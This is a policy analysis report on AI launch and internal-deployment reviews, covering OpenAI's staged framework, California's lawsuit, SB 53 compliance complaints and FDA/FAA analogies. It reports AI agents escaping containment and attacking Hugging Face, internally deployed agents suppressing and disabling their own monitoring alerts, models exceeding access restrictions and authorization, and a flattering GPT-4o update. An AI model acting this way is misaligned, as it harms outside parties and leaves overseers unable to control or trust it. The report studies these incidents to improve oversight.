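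In August, OpenAI promised a revised Preparedness Framework, which is meant to combine safeguards for training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite of the whole framework, which goes further than OpenAI's own wording. In September, the company added that it was working on a framework to codify its training practices. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published version, so OpenAI has introduced the new practices before publishing the policy that would commit it to them.

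### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The table follows the description in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
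| Internal deployment | Staff use it in real work, outside the isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Further alignment and safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigations of misuse | – |

Internal deployment begins when staff take the model out of the isolated environment, for example by making it available in the employees' version of ChatGPT.

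Before using a new model internally, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of its staff's past programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. It installs the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse that it uses for the public. Employees who use Codex must generally also use a tool that assesses potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

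Moving a model out of isolation is an observable event, so this review doesn't require anyone to determine first that the model is significantly more capable. Internal use also provides evidence for the decision to launch publicly, because OpenAI goes back over the alerts from internal deployment before launch to look for changes in the model's behaviour.

The November account has two weaknesses if treated as a rule, though. The Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, but the account doesn't specify how often it does. The account also describes the company's practice, which the company could change without breaking the Preparedness Framework.

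There is also no review during the research stage, because reviews happen when a model leaves a stage. OpenAI relies instead on better containment. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, uses its strongest models to search for ways out of containment, and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The new automatic stop removes the human delay that mattered in September. For other problems, staff can order a job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order, not counting the time people take to decide.

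EconoTimes reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. If the monitoring works as described, it closes the gap the company admitted in August.

### California's lawsuit

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

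The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety and of endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. According to Boone, Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably harms or endangers the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the lawsuit relies on the state's ban on unfair and unlawful business practices.

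As reported, neither claim depends on a launch. If the state wins, a court could impose requirements on testing and training that SB 53 leaves to the company's own framework. But the court would act after the harm, and its order would bind only OpenAI.

Some of the allegations concern events that outsiders could not count. According to Smalley, the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because it might include both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden file and one that attacked another company. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

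The complaint also cites a report by OpenAI in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI relies more on monitoring once a model leaves isolation, so a review before internal deployment would need to test whether the model can interfere with its own monitoring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the incident openly, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

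Pusateri is right that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Anthropic had four incidents, and Meta confirmed one of its own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). This is a good argument for industry-wide rules, but a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate, since several companies can make the same mistake.

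The parties also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the incident. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo's (2026) NPR report, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI's strongest counterargument is probably the claim in its July post that fixed tests can't anticipate everything a model will do.

But that post also helps the state. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had restored access to its long-running model several weeks earlier, after pausing it for incidents that included the model getting past restrictions on outside access. The company seems to have known before the Hugging Face incident that a persistent model could get out of an isolated environment. That makes the general danger foreseeable, though not necessarily the route the models took or the company they attacked. No court has ruled on this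 yet.

### Is it worth reviewing internal use?

The argument against a review is strongest when only a small group of staff will use the model. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model because it let a limited number of people use it under monitoring. It could then withdraw the model and fix the faults before customers had access. A slow review before any employee could try a model would delay the discovery of such faults, and might mean companies find more of them after launch.

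Reviews and safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The company also said its new security requirements were very expensive and delayed its research. A developer that accepts these expenses and delays may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its own promise to pause.

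A model used inside the company can in some ways do more damage than the same model used by customers. It may have access to the systems that train its successors, and it may lack some of the safeguards the company adds for customers. Tests can also harm people outside the company, such as the staff of Hugging Face, who have not agreed to take part.

The overhead is a reason to keep the review short and automate it where possible, but not to skip it, especially for a model that can use tools without supervision. Most of OpenAI's 20% comes from monitoring the model continuously, which a company may need to do whether or not it also holds a review.

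A company can be required to review a model before staff use it without being required to publish the review. It can test the model and record a decision without telling competitors that the model exists, and a regulator could receive the record in confidence. For most models, publication can wait until launch. But a model that never launches would then escape public reporting, so an incident or a long period of internal use may also need to trigger a public report.

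### When internal use begins

Internal use begins gradually, without a launch date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users "or applying it to certain real-world tasks". By this definition, a researcher who uses an unfinished model to fix a real program has deployed it. OpenAI's November account sets the threshold later, when the model leaves isolation. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address how it reviews a decision to use a model "extensively internally", which could come later still.

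Suppose a company launches a model on 1 June after the following events:

| Date | Event | Rule that might start here | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company is about to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's September guidelines | 92 |
| 20 March | A researcher uses a saved version to fix a real program | The definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* | 73 |
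| 10 April | Fifty engineers get access outside the isolated environment | OpenAI's November stages | 52 |
| 1 May | Most of the company uses the model every day | SB 53's "extensively internally" | 31 |

The company could truthfully say its internal use lasted one month or more than two months, depending on when it starts counting. The finding that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks depends on a similar choice.

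The first use outside isolation is a better time for a full review, because access records can show when it happened and the model can then reach more systems. Reviewing every saved version would be impractical, since a training run can produce many of them and most never do any real work. The company also has to decide whether later versions need another review. If the fifty engineers get a new version every week, a review of the 10 April version will soon be out of date, as happens when a public model is updated.

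That starting point wouldn't cover the July test or the September training run, since both models were supposed to be isolated. For isolated models, a company needs to check the environment as well as the model: what the model can reach, who is monitoring it, and who can stop it. The company should do this before the first run in which the model can use tools, and again whenever someone changes the environment or puts a more capable model into it.

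## Checking from outside whether a launch was reviewed

Employees can look up whether their company reviewed a launch, but a journalist, regulator or customer usually has to work from public documents. These can show when people got access, what the company had promised and what it published, but they rarely show what happened inside the company. An outsider can still learn a lot in six steps.

1. **Fix the date of first outside access.** The public announcement may come later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for everyone on 9 July 2026, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, note that "trusted partners" already had a preview, which came out in June. OpenAI had limited the preview at the US government's request, to allow time for assessments of the model's abilities. If a rule starts with the first third party, the date is in June, unless the partners were mainly evaluating the model.
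2. **Find the policy version in force that day.** Look for an archived copy, since companies replace old versions. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog of material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, so a change could apply to a launch before the public has read about it.
3. **Identify the clause that applies.** Copy its exact words, including qualifiers such as "where appropriate", and decide whether it creates a duty to test, to decide or to publish.
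4. **Find the report and its date.** Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of safety reports on 28 models from nine developers, can speed up the search, but it gives only the month. A report may also have changed since launch. In the change log of Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) records additions on 22 and 29 September.
5. **Check that the report covers the same model and settings.** Compare the version, the amount of computation per answer, the tools and the channel. The addition of 29 September to Astra's card was an appendix on dots, the agents OpenAI launched that day. A copy of the card from 3 September is a report on Astra but tells a reader nothing about dots.
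6. **List what you can't know.** This usually includes whether the company ran tests it didn't publish, and who decided that a rule did or didn't apply.

The last step matters because it is easy to claim too much, particularly from a missing document.

| What you find | What you can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No report, and no clause that requires one | The company published less than it could have | Whether it tested the model |
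| No report by a binding deadline | It probably broke a duty to publish | Whether it tested the model |
| A report on an earlier version | It tested that version | Whether anyone checked that the results still hold |
| A report that leaves out a promised subject | It didn't publish that part in the report | Whether it did the assessment |

### The Midas Project's complaint about Astra

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerns the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 launch in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the group's case and OpenAI's reply.

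A reader can date Astra's public launch to 3 September because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) appeared that day. The Frontier Governance Framework dates from May, before all three releases. To check whether OpenAI changed the framework just before Astra's launch, a reader can start with ConductAtlas (2026), an independent log that recorded versions of the framework's web page on 2 and 4 September. But the commitments are in a PDF linked from that page, so the reader also needs an archived copy of the PDF.

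The framework has four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told them that companies may choose their own rules under SB 53 but then have to follow them.

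The framework's wording is less firm than that. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", without that qualifier. It records the results in a Model Report. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches, but doesn't explicitly promise to publish the tiers.

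OpenAI published system cards for all three releases. The cards follow the older Preparedness Framework, and none of them mentions the tiers or has a section for any of the four categories. These omissions matter more for some categories than for others.

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | What a reader can learn about Astra anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which it defines in almost the same words as Tier 3 |
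| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | OpenAI published biology results, and its definition of High closely matches Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None described; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | No tier, but there was no defined tier to assign |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Related test results, but no overall finding |

For cyber offence, the complaint is mostly about a missing label. For manipulation it is weak, because OpenAI never described the tiers.

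The complaint is strongest on loss of control, which the Midas Project points out is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could reply that it covers much of the subject under other names, since it tracks AI self-improvement and Astra's card includes alignment tests. But a reader can't tell from these results whether OpenAI thinks Astra has reached Tier 2. That tier describes a model that can do sustained expert work and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Whether Astra has reached it matters because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring.

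The qualifier "where appropriate and practicable" might excuse a missing tier, particularly since OpenAI warns that the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially. But it is a poor excuse for having no assessment at all, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan and Forlini that the company was "confident" it had complied with SB 53, and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. The company added that the newer document explained how its practices under the Preparedness Framework matched particular legal requirements.

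This plausibly explains why the cards look as they do, but it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. If OpenAI never made the assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework. If it made the assessment and kept it private, it may have left required material out of its transparency report, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The Model Report might settle the matter, but OpenAI has given it only to European regulators, so outsiders can't read it.

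A journalist could therefore accurately write that OpenAI published no tiers for three releases and no overall finding on loss of control. The journalist would need evidence from inside the company to write that OpenAI launched Astra without assessing loss of control.

### The earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a different kind of complaint in February 2026, about the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model rated High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before launch.

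OpenAI had published a safety report with the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, so this time the argument was about what a clause meant. The company acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had included this clarification in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

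Someone checking the launch should start from the wording in force before it and treat the clarification as OpenAI's argument about what that wording meant. Otherwise a company could change a rule in the same report meant to show it followed the rule. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

OpenAI's reading also leaves open whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The company concluded that the model had not demonstrated this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI probably hadn't done enough if it had to rule autonomy out, but its decision is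 easier to defend if it had to add safeguards only after finding positive evidence of autonomy.

The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework as the document SB 53 made binding. The Frontier Governance Framework has since taken over that role, so the same complaint about a launch today would have a weaker legal basis.

Neither complaint has led to a public finding. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, the California Attorney General said the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

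The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't decide the matter either. On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites other laws, not SB 53. It does accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", but that accusation is about how the company tested its models before the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't support the claim about missing tiers.

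### Grok 4, and why late reports are hard to count

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. TechCrunch reported that month that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the company for it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results. Its model card is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

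The first and fourth steps of the procedure are easy here because both dates are public, but the third is harder. xAI had promised in Seoul in 2024 to write a safety policy, but at the time of the launch it had published only a draft, which applied to models not yet in development. Critics could fairly say that xAI had fallen behind the industry's normal practice, but it is difficult to name a clause it broke. SB 53, which now sets a deadline for such reports, was not yet in force.

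Individual cases like this can't show how common late reports are, because people notice the worst ones. To count them properly, someone would need to start from a list of launches, find the report for each, and measure the delay. Starting from the reports would leave out launches that never had one. Free Systems' index has this limitation, but it is useful for comparing what companies disclose.

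The result would also depend on what counts as a launch. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the first public access but 62 days before general availability, so one researcher could count it as late and another as early. A count would also need a rule for cases like GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI published some safety results a month after the API launch but no system card. Those results could be counted as a late report or as no report. Anyone publishing such a count should give at least two figures, one measured from first outside access and one from general availability.

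Existing scorecards mostly measure things other than whether a launch was reviewed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

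Those scores measure how much the companies promised, compared with a demanding standard. Whatever its score, a company may publish its reports on time or late. But low scores do make outside checking harder. The study found many elements missing or under-specified, and outsiders need a clear commitment to show that a company broke it.

### What outsiders can't see

**Whether the law covers the model.** Coverage under SB 53 depends on training computation, which outsiders can usually only estimate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of the computation used in o3's final training run, and another zero on disclosure of the total including experiments. An estimate may be far enough above the threshold to settle the question for a company's largest models, but it often won't be for a small or distilled model.

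When an employee decides that an update is routine and therefore out of scope for review, there may be no report and no record. From outside, this looks the same as a full review that the company chose not to publish, or an oversight in which nobody asked whether the policy applied.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). This is good evidence that the company's reviews can stop a launch. But the public knows about it only because OpenAI disclosed it, and companies have more reason to publicise a cautious decision than a careless one. Nobody outside the company can calculate what share of its models fail the review.

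Some confidential reports go only to governments. A journalist can ask the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services whether it received one, but may not get an answer.

Developers must describe what they redact from a Californian report, so a checker can at least list the gaps. It may be sensible for a company to withhold the details of a biology test, but if it withholds the result, readers can't tell whether the model crossed a threshold.

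Even a regulator with the legal power to demand documents may not get a complete record. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations, though this is one side's allegation.

The company may not have a complete record. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The victims of an incident are therefore worth asking, since they sometimes know more than the developer's press office.

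A checker can also get more out of a company by asking narrow questions, such as who decided whether the policy applied, on what date, under which clause and compared with which earlier model. In the Astra case, a checker could ask, "Did OpenAI assign this model a tier for loss of control before 3 September?" A broad question such as "Was the model safe?" invites a general answer about the company's commitment to safety. A refusal to answer a narrow question proves nothing, but it shows readers exactly what the company won't confirm.

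### Whistleblowers, outside reviews and the state

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised California's law for lacking any systematic way to verify compliance. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The two Midas complaints fit this prediction, since both began with a small nonprofit reading published documents.

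Whistleblowers can supply what those documents leave out. SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report violations of the law, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them every month on what they have done in response. A safety team member who knows that colleagues wrongly classed a dangerous model as routine could use this channel or go to the Attorney General.

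SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product manager who sees a launch skip its review may not qualify. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not tips to journalists. If a company breaks a purely voluntary policy without creating a serious danger, the employee may have no SB 53 violation to report. Other employment laws may help in these cases, but an employee would be wise to get legal advice before reporting.

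Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, as KQED notes, and SB 53 also lets members of the public report them. A customer who sees a model do something dangerous can therefore tell the state without first proving that the developer skipped a review.

An outside review of compliance would be more systematic than waiting for tips. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic planned to commission one about once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were correct. This is narrower than METR's review of the August Risk Report, which examined Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, but it would be more useful for settling a dispute over a launch.

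The value of an outside check depends on which launches the reviewer examines. If the company hands over only the files of models it reviewed, the reviewer will find a safety review every time. The reviewer should get a list of everything the company made available during the year, including updates, partner tests and internal releases, and choose some launches that the company considered out of scope. Suppose a company made 200 changes and wrongly exempted ten of them. A reviewer who checked 30 at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one mistake. Choosing the riskiest changes would probably do better.

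*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a report on how to implement SB 53, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on 10 November 2026. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. This sounds more optimistic than ARI's view, but the two are compatible, because the law gives the state information and the power to sue, while much of the work of verification still has to be organised. The report itself calls for California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

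The contributors know the subject from several sides, which gives the report practical authority. Since working on it, one has moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Readers may want to keep the industry connections in mind.

Independent evaluators could help with disputes over what a model can do, such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. They would be less able to check a company's decision that a launch is out of scope, unless they also had access to the company's records. Better incident reports would reveal some unreviewed models, but only after something had gone wrong.

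The report also lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California has to make early. Some companies may be open to stricter rules, since OpenAI asked the state in August to add requirements to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). More detail would help most with complaints like the one about Astra. If OpenAI's framework required a loss-of-control tier for every covered model, published in the system card on launch day, anyone could check compliance by reading the card.

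## Writing a trigger that covers the launches that matter

Anyone drafting a policy or law on AI launches must make four main choices: what triggers a review, which earlier model to compare the new one with, whether the rule covers a launch by default, and who decides doubtful cases. American regulators of medical devices and aircraft have had to make the same choices, because manufacturers keep changing products that have already passed review.

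For many medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new submission, called a 510(k), for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a changed aircraft design must meet the latest safety standards or may still follow some older ones. If the change is so extensive that nearly everything needs checking again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, which approves a whole design.

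### What sets off the review

A capability trigger is closest to what people worry about, but a developer has to test a model to learn whether the trigger applies. A developer knows the computing power used to train a model in advance, but it stays the same when the developer rewrites a prompt, adds a browser or opens the model to new users. Access is easy to observe because the developer's logs show who could use a model and when, but an access trigger also covers many harmless launches. A date is the hardest trigger to dispute, but with a review every six months, a harmful change made on a random day would wait three months on average.

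Combining these criteria works better than using any one alone. A law can use computing power to determine which developers and models it covers, and new access and elapsed time to determine when a company has to review a model. The model's capabilities can then determine how thorough the review is, because the company will have test results by that point.

The FDA's wording also handles uncertainty well. A manufacturer has to file if a change *could* significantly affect safety, for better or worse, even if its test results are good. If a manufacturer decides not to file and then finds something unexpected in routine testing, it should reconsider and may have to file after all. An AI policy could copy both rules. A company would have to review a launch that could plausibly be dangerous even if the system had a good benchmark score, and it would have to reconsider a decision to skip the review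 if it got a strange result.

### Which model to compare it with

Small updates can add up, so a rule that compares each version only with the one before may never require a review. The FDA instead has manufacturers compare a changed device with the version in their most recently cleared submission. They can make many small changes without filing, but must file once the combined effect is large enough. The new submission should also describe relevant earlier changes that didn't require a filing. An AI company could similarly use each system card to list every update since the last one.

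The FAA introduced its rule for changed aircraft because incremental changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product" (FAA, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*). The agency now considers each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

Aviation authorities are still arguing about whether to measure design changes against a fixed baseline. An international group of regulators wants a "reference type design", a configuration that complies as a whole with one edition of the standards. The FAA would measure accumulated changes against it when deciding whether an aircraft needs a new type certificate. In its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an advisory body, says it does not generally favour the idea but proposes a definition in case the FAA goes ahead.

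The requirement to comply *as a whole* would be useful for AI. If half the findings in a model's review came from an earlier model, it shouldn't become the new comparison model. Otherwise, a series of short reviews could keep updating the comparison model without anyone examining a complete model. A policy should also require a comparison with the previous version.

### Covered by default, or only if listed

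A list of covered launches is easy to follow, but it goes out of date when a company invents a new kind of release. If a rule covers everything that isn't exempt, nobody has to foresee always-on agents or "experimental" previews. The aircraft rule works this way. eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* requires a change to meet the latest standards unless an exception applies, such as when the FAA finds that the change is not significant or that compliance would be impractical.

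The name of a change shouldn't matter under either approach. The FDA treats a "bug fix", a "patch" and a "tweak" as design changes. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) calls an aircraft's model name a business decision and notes that vastly different aircraft can share a name, while some with minimal differences have different names.

The FDA also suggests two sensible exemptions. A change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new submission, and neither does one that only returns a device to its cleared specification. For AI, the second exemption would let a company quickly restore a version it had already reviewed. It wouldn't cover an emergency prompt change, so a drafter should let urgent fixes go live at once and require a check within, say, three days.

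### Who decides, and who can find out

Device manufacturers decide for themselves whether a change needs a submission. They must document the decision and show their records to an FDA investigator who asks. If a change needs a submission, they can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. Aircraft manufacturers only propose a classification for a change, and the FAA makes and records the decision.

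The FDA's approach is more practical for AI, since a company may have dozens of doubtful cases a year and want an answer within days. But the person who decides shouldn't be responsible for the launch. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies set up a board and a team to supervise internal deployment. A company could use the same arrangement for exemptions, with the team handling routine cases and the board handling disputes.

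Each exemption should have a short record that lists the launch, the clause, the comparison model and the person who signed. Publishing these records would let outsiders challenge a bad decision, but it could also reveal unreleased models. A company could therefore publish the records for models already in public use and give the others to a regulator in confidence.

### How the aircraft rule failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

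Regulators first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to the existing design. The MAX had new engines and a flight-control function called MCAS, which counteracted the aircraft's tendency to pitch up in some conditions. Two MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. According to CBS News, a failed sensor had set off MCAS in both crashes.

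At the FAA's request, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the 737 MAX's certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed products. The process worked for discrete changes, but it did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. It also let Boeing and the FAA skip reassessing parts of the aircraft that the changes supposedly didn't affect.

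Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it for low speeds during development, and it went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Someone who relied on an early description would have underestimated the later system.

Members of the team recommended that regulators require an evaluation of how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, with more work for changes that have more impact. For AI, this means testing the product people will use, with its prompt, tools, memory and filters. Testing each change separately isn't enough, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update.

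### Where the comparisons break down

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and got it in March 2017. An application to change a large airliner stays valid for five years. AI companies may update a model every week, so a regulator that took even a month to review each change would always be several versions behind.

The FDA has a partial answer to this problem. It lets manufacturers of devices that use AI submit a plan for future changes along with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe:

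- the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
- what effect they are likely to have.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need a new submission.

An AI company could use such a plan for routine prompt edits or monthly updates to a chatbot's knowledge. The plan would list the tests and the scores that rule out automatic release. It would require a separate review for new tools or higher limits on computation. But it would work badly for a large training run, because the company can't describe unexpected abilities in advance.

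Aircraft engineers can often identify the parts that a change affects, and the FDA notes that unintended effects are less likely in software with a planned, modular structure. A language model isn't as clearly divided into parts, so a company can't assume that further training leaves any of its behaviour unaffected. A medical device also has an intended use, which helps a reviewer decide which effects matter, but people use a chatbot for almost anything.

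AI companies have some advantages over aircraft makers. They can rerun thousands of automated tests overnight, which nobody can do with test flights, and they can restore an older version of a hosted model in about a day. Being able to reverse a change is a good reason to allow a lighter review, but this reason doesn't apply to downloadable weights or to a model that could cause serious harm within hours.

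### Three rules tested on five launches

The following three rules show how much difference the drafting makes.

1. **Capability jump only.** The company reviews a model if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than any it has already reviewed.
2. **New outside access.** The company reviews a model before people outside get a model they haven't had before, or get an existing one through a new channel. Updates to a model they already use don't count.
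3. **Combined rule.** The company does a quick check before anyone, including staff, gets a new model or version, and before a model gets new tools or a new channel. It compares the model with both the previous version and the last fully reviewed one. It does a full review if the check can't rule out a significant increase in risk, or if the accumulated changes pass a set limit. It also does a full review of its most capable models every six months.

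To compare the work involved, imagine a company that trains six models in a year, two of them much more capable than anything it has reviewed. It launches four of the six, each first to partners, then through an API, then in an app. On ten other occasions, it gives staff a new model or gives a model new tools. It also makes 40 updates. A full review takes 30 days of staff time, a quick check takes one day, and one in ten quick checks leads to a full review. These numbers are invented to give a sense of the proportions.

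| Launch | Capability jump only | New outside access | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | Covered, if Microsoft recognised the jump | Covered, unless Microsoft called the new model an update | Covered |
| GPT-4.1 | Probably not covered | Covered in the API, and again in ChatGPT | Covered |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Covered, once tests revealed the jump | Covered before partners got access, but not before staff did | Covered before staff got access |
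| OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face incident | Unclear | Not covered | Covered before it got tools for the test |
| **Work in the imaginary year** | 2 full reviews: 60 days | 12 full reviews: 360 days | 62 quick checks and about 8 full reviews: 302 days |

The capability rule appears to require little work partly because the 60 days don't include the tests a company needs to discover a jump in capability. The outside-access rule is easier to check, but it gives a company a reason to keep its best models in-house for longer. Stix and colleagues already expected competition to lead companies to do this.

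The combined rule covers all five launches and still takes less time than the outside-access rule, because most of its reviews are quick checks. If they were all full reviews, the combined rule would take 1,920 days. A company could also use quick checks under the outside-access rule, which would then take much less time but still miss two of the launches.

Even when a trigger covers a launch, the review can miss the problem. A quick check of the GPT-4o update would have needed a test for flattery to find the flaw, and a check before the Hugging Face incident could have missed the route the models used to get out. A company can also ignore the rule, as Microsoft reportedly did in India.

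### Delay, box-ticking and relabelling

A broad trigger can fail politically if companies think it will slow them down too much. In 2011 the FDA issued draft guidance on when a changed device needs a submission. Manufacturers claimed it would have "exponentially increased" the number of submissions, and Congress withdrew it in 2012, as the law firm Sidley (2017) recounts. The FDA didn't publish final replacements until 2017. Boeing similarly warned that a revision to the aircraft rule might add to its administrative burden, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

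Delay can also make people less safe, for example if a security fix has to wait behind a minor feature. Exemptions for urgent fixes help with this, and a time limit on quick checks would help with ordinary launches. Singer and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A drafter can partly avoid this by starting with broad coverage and short checks, then using the records to identify kinds of launch that never cause trouble and exempting them later.

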